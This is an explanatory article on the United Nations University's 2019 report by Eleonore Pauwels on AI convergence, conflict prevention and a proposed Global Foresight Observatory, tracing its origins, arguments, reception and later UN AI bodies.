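# The United Nations University's 2019 Report and Launch Event on AI, Converging Risks and Conflict Prevention

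## The UN meetings of 2018 that led to the report

In 2019 the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) published *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*, a 76-page report by Eleonore Pauwels. Pauwels argued that artificial intelligence (AI), combined with other powerful technologies, creates dangers that the UN has few means of foreseeing, and she proposed a UN-led observatory to study them. The university launched the report at an event with nearly the same title, *A New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*.

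Pauwels calls such a combination "AI convergence". The technologies that combine with AI include biotechnology, cyber tools, robotics, additive manufacturing (3D printing and related industrial methods) and affective computing, which is software that detects or imitates emotion. She had worked on the idea before she came to the UN. During 2018 she took it to a symposium, an online platform and a seminar, and its focus shifted from inequality towards security.

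### The centre, the author and the prevention agenda

UNU-CPR was then a New York think tank within the UN system. It conducted its research independently and had no authority over states or UN departments. Pauwels was its Research Fellow on Emerging Cybertechnologies in 2018 and 2019, according to the Global Center's *Eleonore Pauwels*. Before that, she spent ten years in the science and technology programme of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, where she led the Anticipatory Intelligence Lab. She had previously been an official of the European Commission.

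The theme came from Eleonore Pauwels's earlier work, as her list of publications in the Wilson Center's *Eleonore Pauwels* shows. Between September and November 2017, she co-wrote policy briefs on networked biology laboratories, the convergence of genome editing and AI, and a race between the United States and China in AI and genomics. The UN added the goal of prevention.

The prevention agenda is the UN's effort to stop violent conflict and other crises before they break out. According to Security Council Report's *Conflict Prevention* (2017), its formal basis is the identical resolutions that the General Assembly and the Security Council adopted on 27 April 2016. They define "sustaining peace" to include preventing the outbreak, escalation, continuation and recurrence of conflict, a definition broad enough to cover technologies that are not considered weapons. The resolutions assign the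 task to all three branches of UN work: peace and security, human rights, and sustainable development.

António Guterres became Secretary-General in January 2017. That month, in *Remarks to the Security Council Open Debate*, Guterres (2017) told the Council that prevention was "not merely a priority, but the priority". He complained that the UN spent far more time and money responding to crises than preventing them, and that its response to interlinked causes was fragmented. A new senior adviser was to map the UN system's prevention capacities and join them into one platform for early detection and action. Guterres traced most conflicts to competition for power and resources, inequality, exclusion and weak institutions, and said that climate change, population growth and the globalization of crime and terrorism made them worse. He did not list technology, a gap that Pauwels's report would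 address.

Diplomats already used the term "dual-use" for technologies that serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, applied the idea to AI in an April 2018 article, *Making Sure Artificial Intelligence is Harnessed for Good*. In the version on AI for Good, the website of a UN summit series, Nakamitsu wrote that new technologies could transform society but that people could also repurpose them "for malicious ends". Nakamitsu also admitted to having known little about AI when taking up the post a year earlier, which suggests the subject was still new to the UN's disarmament office.

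### "Governing Artificial Intelligence", 22 June 2018

UNU-CPR convened the symposium with the International Peace Institute, a think tank opposite UN headquarters. The centre had described its plans in an entry for *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2018* (2018), a compendium from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies. The one-day symposium was to begin a year-long effort and be live-streamed to a global audience. The entry also announced a broader programme on the convergence of technologies, including biotechnology and AI, with foresight as one of its methods. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, often through scenarios, to inform decisions made now. Convergence and foresight both became main parts of the 2019 report.

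The International Peace Institute's agenda, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists James Cockayne, director of the university's New York office, among those giving the welcome. Keynotes follow from Greg Corrado, a principal scientist at Google, and Fabrizio Hochschild, the Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination in Guterres's office. Five sessions, each titled with a question, fill the rest of the day.

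| Session | Main speakers on the agenda |
|---|---|
| I. Does the AI race threaten international peace and security? | Izumi Nakamitsu; Amandeep Gill, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament; Jing de Jong-Chen, Microsoft; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge |
| II. Will AI bring sustainable development or unsustainable inequality? | Lana Zaki Nusseibeh, ambassador of the United Arab Emirates; Michael Sung, Fudan University; Eleonore Pauwels; David Li, Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab |
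| III. What would effective global public policy on AI look like? | Francesca Rossi, IBM; Urs Gasser, Harvard; Janet Haven, Data and Society |
| IV. Why should we design and deploy human-compatible AI? | Andrew Gilmour, UN human rights office; Dinah PoKempner, Human Rights Watch; Mark Nitzberg, University of California, Berkeley; Joy Buolamwini, Algorithmic Justice League |
| V. Toward responsible governance of AI: how do we get there? | Sheila Jasanoff, Harvard; Gary Marcus, New York University; Danil Kerimi, World Economic Forum; Ursula Wynhoven, ITU |

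The agenda shows that the organizers scheduled Nakamitsu, Gill, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hochschild and Cockayne, but not that they attended. There is better evidence for Buolamwini, PoKempner and Li. Pauwels (2018), in *The Ethical Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay she published five weeks later, recalled Buolamwini's demonstration that facial recognition systems fail on African-American faces, PoKempner's call to assess how particular uses of AI might violate particular human rights, and Li's remark about "AI from the street".

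For the first session, the organizers described a global AI arms race in which at least four of the Security Council's five permanent members had put AI at the centre of their grand strategies. They left open whether the race was inevitable, because size leads to further growth in a data economy, or whether protectionist governments had caused it. The speakers were to discuss what the race meant for the UN's work on peace and security, and whether AI could help with that work. The third session contrasted "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build without asking first, with the precautionary principle. The fourth started from the premise that any ethics of AI should build on human rights law, and the last was about which institutions were needed to address the risks and what part the UN should play.

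For the second session, the one with Pauwels, the organizers wrote that the convergence of AI with new biotechnologies and large data sets would be a major factor in deciding which communities, organizations and countries gained most from AI and which fell behind. The UN was therefore already considering AI and biotechnology together half a year before the report, but as a question of who would benefit. The session on peace and security covered rivalry between states but not convergence, which the 2019 report would later connect to peace and security.

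### Pauwels and Li on the sidelines

During the symposium, Samir Ashraf, an editor at the Global Observatory, interviewed Pauwels and Li together for *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN*, which the publication edited for length. They agreed on many points. Li wanted AI tools to be as close as possible to the people who would use them, and gave the example of an open-source device for detecting malaria that a local entrepreneur could build in a makerspace, a small public workshop. Pauwels welcomed this as a move from a top-down to a bottom-up approach, and a large change for the UN.

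Li objected that people in New York and Geneva talked about AI as though it were a nuclear bomb, something to "contain, monitor, and supervise", when it was a varied tool. In Li's view, treating AI as something in a box leads to a dispute over who manages the box, and whoever wins may end up treating people as data. Li also rejected the fear that AI will replace workers, calling it "a very Western-centric narrative". Li said that 60 per cent of the world's population is in the informal economy and has no regular job to lose, and that neither cash machines nor factory automation had really reduced employment. The point about the informal economy is weaker than it sounds, because a street trader can still lose customers to a cheaper service. Pauwels acknowledged that AI can automate tasks such as recognizing anthrax, or tumours in radiology, but thought human creativity could stay at the core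 of the work.

When Ashraf asked about risks, she said that AI in itself was "just a form of enhanced computation" and that its convergence with other domains and technologies was more interesting. For example, she said, applying AI to biometric databases raises the danger of identity theft. AI can also automate a hacking campaign, or recognize the pattern of one and stop it. Linked biology laboratories might identify new diseases early, but the links would carry obvious risks.

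Neither Li nor Pauwels thought AI could be isolated, but they drew different conclusions. Li saw the danger largely in those who wanted to supervise AI, and proposed wider access as the remedy. Pauwels wanted a human rights framework for designing algorithms, and help for designers and policymakers in weighing their goals. Her position is harder to put into practice, because if the risk arises from combining AI with other fields, inspecting AI alone will not reveal it, and someone has to monitor several fields at once. The observatory she proposed in 2019 was meant to address this problem.

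Her July essay went further, following an argument from science and technology studies that complex technologies are "dual-nature, not just dual-use" because designers build purposes and priorities into them. Such technologies can therefore cause harm even without a malicious user. The essay also linked convergence to geopolitics, which the June agenda had not done. She warned that tensions might rise when states able to harness AI turned the biological data of other countries' populations into a commodity. She asked governments to share knowledge in "strategic foresight dialogues" to counter the rhetoric of an AI race.

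### The mandate, the platform and the December seminar

In September 2018 Guterres issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018), an internal plan for how the UN system should use and engage with AI, biotechnology, robotics and other new fields. The Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination was responsible for coordinating it, and the June agenda had listed Hochschild in that post. In October UNU-CPR opened its AI and Global Governance platform, an online series of articles led by Pauwels. In their 14 October announcement, *AI & Global Governance*, Cockayne and Pauwels (2018) wrote that a mandate to the university in the Strategy had encouraged the centre.

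The Strategy contains little that could be called a mandate. In its closing paragraphs, Guterres committed his office and several UN departments to working with the university on a "digital participatory platform", which would gather feedback on how the UN could better engage with outsiders and with new technologies. The platform was for comments on the Strategy itself, and the university was one of several partners. This falls short of a forum on the global governance of AI, and even further short of a study of conflict risk. Another passage provides a better basis for the later report. In it, Guterres promised to consult on how the UN could serve as a platform for technology issues that might threaten international peace and security and that no existing instrument covered.

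Cockayne and Pauwels intended their platform to help member states and UN agencies work out their roles in governing AI. They asked what kind of competition between political systems AI would spark, whether governing bodies had the knowledge and foresight to discuss it, and what role, if any, remained for an organization made up of states. They hoped for contributions from heads of AI research programmes and corporate laboratories, people who study AI in humanitarian work, and people who foster grassroots innovation.

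The earliest articles brought in some of these. Li's *AI & Global Governance: AI for Mass Flourishing* (2018) appeared the day after the announcement and described engineers in Shenzhen sharing designs with an incubator in Ghana. The version in the university's magazine, *Artificial Intelligence for Mass Flourishing*, credits Pauwels as co-author. It makes a concession that Li had not made in June by asking the UN and the World Bank to discuss how to "empower and oversee" such networks. Rohinton Medhora, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, followed on 28 October with *Three Paths Towards a Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

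By this time security had become more prominent. In June the organizers had linked the convergence of AI with biotechnology to inequality. The World Economic Forum's *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, an article that introduced the platform to business readers, listed this convergence among three challenges for the UN and described it as having "significant implications for global security".

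On 3 December 2018, the Policy and Mediation Division of the UN's Department of Political Affairs, the department responsible for preventive diplomacy, hosted a seminar by Pauwels on the "New Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence". According to the United Nations (2018), she discussed distrust of AI among states, its hostile uses, disinformation, the privacy of personal and biological data, inequality between countries, and the need for governance. The seminar's title resembles that of the later report, and the division was an obvious reader for it, but this does not show that the division commissioned it. The case that the 2018 meetings shaped the report rests on their common author, a recurring theme and a recurring phrase. On 21 December, the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (2018), published an article on AI convergence as a risk to global security.

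## What the 2019 report argued and proposed

The university's page for Pauwels's work lists the report's four parts: an analysis of trends in AI convergence, scenarios of opportunities and risks, principles for responsible innovation, and a recommendation for a foresight capacity within the UN. Pauwels made much of the same case in two shorter pieces, the December 2018 article in the *UN Chronicle* and the World Economic Forum's *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli* (2019), which presented the finished report to business readers. Below, her arguments about surveillance, deepfakes and competition for data come from the *Chronicle* article, her argument about biotechnology comes from the 2019 article, and the three implications come from the report's conclusions.

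### How convergence creates risk

As an example of AI convergence, Pauwels wrote in the *UN Chronicle* that the learning algorithms used to diagnose retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in rural India can also search genomic data for signs of cancer. A method that finds patterns in one kind of data often works on other kinds, so progress in AI spreads into fields that have their own experts, regulators and weaknesses.

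Converging risks are dangers that arise from combinations of technologies and that no single technology would pose alone. Pauwels thought the UN was badly placed to see them, partly because companies, groups and individuals increasingly control these technologies while the UN works between states. She also criticized governments for regulating most of the fields separately, without a good understanding of how they interact.

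The idea did not begin with her. The OECD's *Technology convergence* describes a trend that science policy experts noted long ago and that AI, biotechnology and materials science have strengthened. More recently, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, located AI risk in the interactions between AI tools and the institutions that use them. It uses a standard formula from national security:

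Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in systems and institutions, and consequence is the resulting harm. AI may increase all three at once by helping attackers, making systems more opaque and leaving less time to respond. Because the terms multiply, doubling each would raise the risk eightfold, while a specialist who watched only one term would see only a doubling. Nobody can measure the terms that precisely, but the arithmetic helps explain why Pauwels objected to studying each technology alone.

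### Four routes to conflict

**Surveillance.** A camera with facial recognition can identify a person. If its operator adds genetic records, financial data and a reading of the person's emotions, the operator can also use the system to predict the person's behaviour and try to influence it. Pauwels cited a project in China that collected photographs and saliva from 5,000 school students without informed consent, and a company developing software to estimate people's chances of committing a crime. The Global Center on Cooperative Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention* later described systems that learn to classify behaviour and emotions as "normal", "abnormal" or "harmful".

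This is the least developed of the four routes. Pauwels described people losing privacy and self-determination, and the UN becoming less able to protect human rights because private companies own almost all the data. These harms are serious, and human rights are part of the prevention agenda, but the *Chronicle* article does not explain how surveillance would lead to fighting.

**Deepfakes** are videos, images or recordings that AI has altered or created so that people appear to say or do things they never did. Pauwels imagined fake videos of officials laundering money on the eve of an election, or false warnings of epidemics and cyberattacks. A convincing forgery might provoke a government to retaliate before anyone had checked it, and many forgeries over several years might destroy trust between citizens and the state, and among states.

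In the 2019 article, Pauwels gave two examples of false or hateful messages leading to harm. A UN report had confirmed that Facebook posts fuelled hate speech against Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. In India, rumours of child abduction on WhatsApp and Facebook led to more than 30 deaths in the summer of 2018. She did not attribute either case to deepfakes. The examples are good evidence that false stories can lead to deaths, but they also suggest that people intent on violence may not need sophisticated forgeries.

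**Competition for data.** Pauwels expected a "cyber race" in which powerful countries and large technology platforms would compete for data about whole populations, seeking economic, medical and security advantages. One possible result is what she calls "cyber-colonization", in which powerful states or companies use other populations' data to gain control over them. Biological data would make this control more intimate and would be useful for military research and medical defences. Her wording softened during 2018. In the October World Economic Forum article, she called AI's power to influence populations "almost certain to be the theatre for future conflicts". In December she wrote only that it could lead to a cyber race.

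**Attacks on biotechnology.** In one scenario in the 2019 article, hackers corrupt the data that automated biotechnology suppliers depend on, misuse remotely operated laboratories to cause disease, and spread false warnings about contaminated medicines. Pauwels expected public trust in government, laboratories, hospitals and food supplies to suffer most. In *Cyber-biosecurity* (2021), Pauwels called biotechnology's digital infrastructure a global public good and a growing target for data manipulation.

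This route fits the definition of a converging risk better than the other three, because a biosafety inspector, a cybersecurity team and a social media company would each see only part of the attack. It also illustrates what Pauwels called "atomized responsibility", in which developers, users and hackers share the moral responsibility that once belonged to states.

### The benefits

Pauwels expected the same combinations to help prevent crises. Her main example in the *Chronicle* was the Famine Action Mechanism, a World Bank project with the UN and other partners that used AI from Microsoft, Google and Amazon to detect when a food crisis was about to become a famine. The project linked these warnings to funding so that money could arrive sooner. She also mentioned autonomous drones that carried vaccines to rural hospitals in Africa, and work by UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative,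 on how extremist violence affects online hate speech. In the report's conclusions, she wrote that AI convergence could also help prevent human trafficking, reduce civilian casualties, investigate election fraud and mediate conflicts, provided that people with political expertise worked with the algorithms.

In her 2018 interview with the Global Observatory, Pauwels said that many beneficial applications were "at the idea stage or very early in their use". Forecasting has since improved, and according to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), the Violence & Impacts Early Warning System can forecast political violence up to three years ahead. The same work also lists obstacles: institutional inertia, ethical dilemmas and the difficulty of fitting AI analysis into decisions that officials make under pressure. Better forecasts do not by themselves change the priorities that Guterres criticized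 in 2017.

### The three implications

Pauwels ended the report with three implications. The first was that governments and companies need inclusive foresight to adapt to threats that cross several fields. By "inclusive" she meant that poorer countries and underserved groups should help write the scenarios. The literature review *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) quotes her view that the UN could ensure "wider participation, from more vulnerable States or underserved groups". Their participation would also help in practice, because planners in New York may not know how a technology would fail in a country with few hospitals or one mobile network.

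Pauwels expected states in the Global South to be the first targets of virtual conflict and cyber-colonization. A country with weak cybersecurity could lose valuable data to outsiders and become an "ungoverned cyberspace" from which criminals or terrorists operate, which would endanger its neighbours. Powerful states might then compete harder for control. As a remedy, she proposed partnerships in which countries exchange data, talent, technology and security practices to their mutual benefit.

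This part of the argument risks portraying poorer countries as passive. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* finds the same problem throughout writing on AI and geopolitics, which portrays Africa as a battleground for China and the United States and rarely considers what African governments want. It cites Pauwels's description of developing countries as "vulnerable links". A lecture from the Social Science Research Council in New York (SSRC, 2026) adds that the rivalry in Africa does not divide neatly by territory or ideology. Democratic South Africa, for example, uses facial recognition algorithms from Huawei and cameras from Hikvision, both Chinese companies. The word "colonization" obscures the choices that buyers of such systems make, although dependence on a foreign supplier can still give that supplier power over them.

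The last implication was about social cohesion. People who fear that technology will make them useless, and who have no say in how it develops, may lose trust in institutions and in one another. Pauwels asked governments for a "new social contract", including investment in the networks that help communities survive shocks. She gave no measure of cohesion, so it is hard to tell how much AI would contribute to any later decline.

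### Foresight and the Global Foresight Observatory

The United Nations' *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology*, an annex to a later UN report on global risks, shows how foresight can work in practice. The UN team took the ten most interconnected risks from a survey and built four scenarios that differ in how well countries act together. In "Breakdown", countries fail to act together, which worsens a series of natural hazards. In "Status Quo", they coordinate poorly after a global disinformation attack and suffer unevenly. In "Progress", they cooperate better during a pandemic, and in "Breakthrough", they cooperate strongly during a cybersecurity emergency. Officials can look for preparations that would help in more than one scenario.

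Pauwels wanted a permanent body to do such work on AI convergence. According to the university's summary of the report by Pauwels, a strategic foresight team within the UN would convene the Global Foresight Observatory, and a "constellation" of important public and private bodies would take part, using a shared method. The Observatory would have three tasks:

- write scenarios detailed enough to suggest new strategies;
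- identify and involve the people and organizations that matter for each combination of technologies;
- develop coherent and responsible ways to use technology for prevention.

The third task connects the Observatory to the report's principles, which were to guide how the UN and other multilateral bodies deploy innovation. The Observatory was mainly meant to study and prepare, whereas in the *Chronicle* Pauwels had proposed a wider role for the UN system that also included negotiating norms and overseeing standards. Experts consulted for the UK government's *Securing converged technologies* suggested a similar national body, a long-term task force on technology convergence.

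A hypothetical crisis, not taken from the report, shows what the Observatory might do. Suppose two neighbouring countries have a border dispute. A week before an election in one of them, a deepfake video shows its army chief ordering an attack. Hackers have also shut down the defence ministry's website, so the ministry cannot easily deny the order.

Long before such a crisis, the Observatory's foresight team would have written several versions of it, changing one condition at a time: whether the two armies have a direct telephone line, whether voters trust the election authority, how long experts need to examine a video. If the outcome depended heavily on the telephone line, the team would have had a cheap preparation to recommend. It would have looked for participants beyond the two foreign ministries, among broadcasters, mobile operators, social media companies, forensic laboratories and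 local mediators. The participants could then have agreed on who would examine a suspicious video, who would call the other army, and who would tell the public and in which languages.

None of this would force a government to call, or a company to remove the video. If one side wanted a pretext for war, knowing that the video was fake might not stop it. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), which studied deepfake scenarios for European foreign policy, warned that preventing conflict by making societies more resilient works only in the long term, and that political and financial support for it is hard to find.

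Preparation is also more useful when people have agreed what will trigger action. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Panjabi's team had already chosen its trigger, sustained transmission between people. It compared data from nearby emergency rooms with previous years, found nothing unusual, and did not alert the president. To apply this approach, the Observatory would need to attach an observable sign and a specific action to each scenario. Otherwise its participants could agree on a scenario in advance but still disagree during the crisis about whether it had begun.

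### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of Pauwels's warnings are hard to check because they describe what "could" happen and give no dates. By contrast, Katja Bego's *deepfake videos get weaponised*, published on the website of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, predicted that a malicious deepfake would spark a geopolitical incident in 2019, so readers could judge the prediction a year later. A scenario is not wrong merely because it has not happened, but it should identify the right technologies, actors and obstacles. Some of Pauwels's scenarios were specific enough to compare with later events.

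Pauwels was right that convincing forgeries would become widely available. By May 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists, leading general-purpose AI systems could generate realistic synthetic media. The closest match to her warning about forged incidents came in June 2023, when hacked Russian television and radio channels broadcast a fake speech in which Vladimir Putin appeared to declare martial law and mobilization near the Ukrainian border (World Economic Forum, 2023). It was convincing enough for officials in the Belgorod region to warn residents. The hackers combined AI with a cyberattack, as Pauwels expected, but Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so the case cannot show that a deepfake would start one. The target was also not a state in the Global South.

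There is more evidence for 2026 about gradual damage than about sudden escalation. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) says a UN scientific panel on AI reported in July that deceptive AI content can harm civic participation and democratic institutions. Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026) adds the panel's warning that AI may enable novices to commit fraud and spread disinformation, and its finding that many harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged populations. That finding supports Pauwels's concern about who would suffer most, but it does not measure how much trust deepfakes have destroyed, which would test her claim more directly.

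Her claim about escalation may go untested for a long time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to trace the steps from an AI race to war, and finds the hazard and the triggering event hard to specify. A race can raise tension between countries until almost any minor event leads to fighting. If that event were a deepfake, historians would still disagree about how much it had mattered.

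The biological danger has grown since Pauwels outlined a scenario in which hackers corrupt automated systems, but in 2026 the more immediate concern was people asking general-purpose AI models for help. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed five cases of biological misuse and banned the accounts. According to Panjabi, one user was a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Panjabi argues that physical barriers remain, because a person with a written protocol still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory. Panjabi would worry if someone used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgment, or if a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence passed through an automated laboratory. The second concern is close to the one Pauwels raised seven years earlier.

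Someone who misuses a model would also still have much to do before carrying out an attack. In a 2022 brief for the Global Center on Cooperative Security, Pauwels wrote that there was no evidence of terrorists successfully using AI in a large-scale physical attack or cyberattack. Her scenario also leaves out mistakes, which an observatory that looked only for hackers would miss. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) warns that accidental releases from laboratories are already a serious vulnerability while AI is expanding what biologists can do.

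### Whether states and companies would take part

Pauwels acknowledged the main political obstacle to her proposal in the *UN Chronicle*, writing that large companies might see little value in multilateral approaches to lucrative technologies, and that powerful states might prefer their own rules and resist UN involvement, especially in military uses of AI. She answered that the UN could be a bridge between the countries that develop the technology ("tech-leaders") and those that receive it ("tech-takers"), though this assumes that the tech-leaders want one.

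*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected constraining AI with a "new global governance structure" at a Security Council meeting in September 2026. The companies did not behave quite as Pauwels had feared. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council to set safeguards, though asking for rules is easier than obeying them. In October, Donald Trump and leaders of several large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Superintelligence, which, Panjabi writes, leaves companies largely responsible for deciding what their safeguards should look like.

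In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) explain why this problem is hard to avoid. An international body can seldom demand a lot from its members and also attract many of them, and the states that lead in AI may be the most averse to global regulation. New institutions are also slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They nevertheless saw benefits in a foresight capacity, and thought a central organization with real authority could make better use of one.

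The Observatory would avoid some of these difficulties because it would not regulate anyone. A government could join without accepting new rules, and the UN might not need a treaty to begin. But companies and military laboratories hold much of the information the Observatory would need about AI convergence. Without their cooperation, the foresight team would have to base its scenarios on public information.

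## The 2019 launch, its reception and later UN action

### The launch and the date of the report

Little information survives about the launch event. The United Nations University's page lists its title and the New York time zone. The event presented a new report on how AI convergence was spreading among states, non-state groups and transnational bodies, and on how to respond "collectively and innovatively". The exact date, venue, speakers and audience size remain unclear, as does whether the centre held a workshop beforehand.

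The United Nations University's *Events at UNU-CPR*, an undated list, places the launch between the start of the Liechtenstein Initiative, a project on what banks and investors can do against modern slavery, and the presentation of the initiative's blueprint. The initiative began in September 2018 and its blueprint appeared in September 2019, so if the list is in chronological order, the launch took place between those dates.

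Sources give three different publication dates for Pauwels's report. The university's page for the report gives 3 January 2019, while the UN Digital Library's record gives 29 April. The university gave May 2019 when it described the report for the International Telecommunication Union's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2019* (2019). The centre had announced its plans for 2018 in the previous edition of that compendium.

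The report more likely came out in late April or May than in January. The university wrote the compendium entry within months of publication, with Pauwels still listed as the contact. Her article for the World Economic Forum that May also called the report "new". The January date may belong to an earlier draft or be a mistake on the website. A spring publication would suggest a spring launch, but organizations sometimes launch a report weeks after releasing it.

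The May article also publicized the report. Pauwels opened it with malware that researchers had just created to forge images of cancer in hospital CT scans. The forged scans had deceived skilled doctors. She then asked governments and companies to build early-warning systems for forged data. Business readers could recognize that threat more easily than a gap in the UN's prevention agenda, although the example has little to do with war.

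### The UN meeting on AI and crime, 2 April 2019

A meeting at UN Headquarters that spring is much better documented. UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, organized it with INTERPOL and the UN missions of Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The advance notice, UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2019), lists the meeting for 3 to 6 p.m. in Conference Room 11.

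According to UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019), 150 people attended. The panellists and senior speakers included representatives of the New York Police Department, Norway's criminal investigation service, UN Police, a NATO agency, two UN counter-terrorism bodies, Google and PredPol, an American company that sold crime-prediction software. Police and security officials described how they already used AI and robotics. They also discussed how to prepare for criminals and terrorists misusing the technology, protect human rights and explain an AI system's decisions.

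Vladimir Voronkov, the UN's counter-terrorism chief, called the subject urgent because new technologies appeared every day (*Statement by Mr. Vladimir Voronkov*, 2019). UNICRI's director, Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, warned that it would be hard to translate human rights law into code, and that the risk of harm was too great to lose sight of that law.

Like the participants in the April meeting, Pauwels was concerned about misuse and human rights. They treated AI largely as a tool that police and criminals might both use, whereas she was more interested in what happens when AI combines with biotechnology or cyber tools. She had also cited crime-prediction software as an example of dangerous surveillance. UNICRI's account of the meeting mentions neither Pauwels nor the university, so it is evidence of what UN diplomats were discussing that spring, but not of how they received her report.

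UNICRI and INTERPOL had held a global meeting on AI for law enforcement in July 2018, presented a report of it in April, and planned another for July 2019 in Singapore. Police forces also had an obvious reason to keep coming. Her proposed observatory on AI convergence lacked that advantage, because its subject cut across all professions and gave no single one the same reason to attend.

### Reception

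The compendium presented the report to other UN organizations. On 23 September 2019, the members of a UN partnership on AI discussed the compendium in New York and agreed to publish it and share it with the Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organizations. The university's entry summarized the Global Foresight Observatory and described the university's own report as "landmark".

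Other entries in the International Telecommunication Union's volume suggest that some in the UN might have been interested in an observatory. The Food and Agriculture Organization thought AI's most important role was to predict unexpected events, threats and crises, so that governments could deal with hunger or migration earlier. The World Food Programme was considering a project on the ethics of AI in humanitarian aid, including how AI-based risk assessments could "fuel armed conflict". This complicates the hope that better prediction helps prevention, because an armed group could use a forecast of food shortages to find desperate districts, just as an aid agency could use it to decide where to send grain.

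Funding was another obstacle, since a permanent observatory would have needed it every year. The UN Research Institute for Social Development, which had published a series of essays on technology and human rights, reported great interest in the subject but said it was difficult to turn that interest into solid research funding.

Outside the UN, Cihon and colleagues cited the report in 2020 for a single, cautious sentence on the possible benefits of a foresight capacity. They recommended designing any central institution with great care and meanwhile monitoring whether the existing organizations were coordinating themselves.

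They also warned that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target, and pointed to undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. This was a general warning, not directed at Pauwels, but it also applies to the Observatory. Pauwels wanted companies to take part in the Observatory because they control much of the technology. Taking part would let companies influence which scenarios the Observatory wrote, and a company might prefer scenarios in which the danger came from hackers rather than from its own products.

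*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* cites a 2019 work by Pauwels, probably the report, with mixed approval. It counts her among the writers who give poorer countries a narrow role, but also draws on her argument for including them in foresight.

These citations show that researchers outside the UN knew her work within a few years. They are weak evidence that it influenced policy. To adopt the proposal, the UN would have had to give the Observatory a mandate, staff and a budget, and a sentence in an academic paper doesn't show that it did.

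### Foresight and assessment at the UN

The UN expanded its work on future risks but divided it among several bodies. The UN Global Risk Report, which built its four scenarios from a survey of connected risks, came closest to the method Pauwels had proposed.

Starting from connections between risks partly addresses her complaint that governments regulate each technology separately. But a survey mainly identifies connections that its respondents already know about. If only a few specialists understood how an attacker could take over a remotely operated laboratory, their answers would barely affect the overall results. To study AI convergence, a team would need to vary the technologies as well as the level of cooperation between countries, for instance by asking how the same pandemic would unfold if forged medical data had delayed its detection.

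The UN's work specifically on AI developed separately. Guterres's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation proposed an advisory body on AI, which he formed in October 2023. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a network to develop countries' skills, a global fund and an AI office in the UN Secretariat, and discussed whether the world needed an international AI agency. Its annexes contain responses to a "Risk Global Pulse Check" and an "opportunity scan". Both are forms of horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. Foresight can draw on these signs, but it also involves working out where they might lead and what to do about them.

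The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came next. The United Nations University's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes it as following years of groundwork by the Advisory Body. The article features Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, Head of Anticipatory Action and Innovation at UNU-CPR. Her role shows that the centre still worked on anticipating risks, but not that she was continuing Eleonore Pauwels's project.

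The Panel has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines. Guterres told them at their first meeting that they had a huge responsibility to help shape how people use AI, according to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*. They published their first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The United Nations expects them to write thematic briefs as AI develops, in addition to regular assessments.

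The briefs matter because a yearly assessment can quickly become outdated. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, told UN News (2026) that AI was advancing faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Pauwels made a similar argument for foresight in 2019.

| | Global Foresight Observatory (proposed) | UN Global Risk Report | Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None; Pauwels proposed that the UN convene it | A UN study of global risks | Evidence-based assessment of AI for policymakers and the public |
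| Participants | Public and private bodies, with a UN foresight team | A UN team and survey respondents | 40 experts |
| Subject | AI combined with other technologies | Global risks of many kinds | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Main task | Write scenarios, involve the people who matter, and plan responsible uses of technology for prevention | Find connected risks and write scenarios | Publish regular assessments and thematic briefs |

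Because its members are experts, the Panel can judge evidence without first negotiating a position among governments and companies. If officials worried about a deepfake video before an election, the Panel could tell them how reliable detection is. The Observatory would have included some of the organizations that must act on that answer, such as broadcasters and social media companies, but they would also have had their own interests to protect.

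The two approaches could work together. A thematic brief on AI and biotechnology would help scenario writers avoid describing implausible attacks, and the experts could use a scenario to learn which uncertainties matter most to officials. But the Panel's task is to assess the evidence on AI, not to run a permanent exercise on AI convergence.

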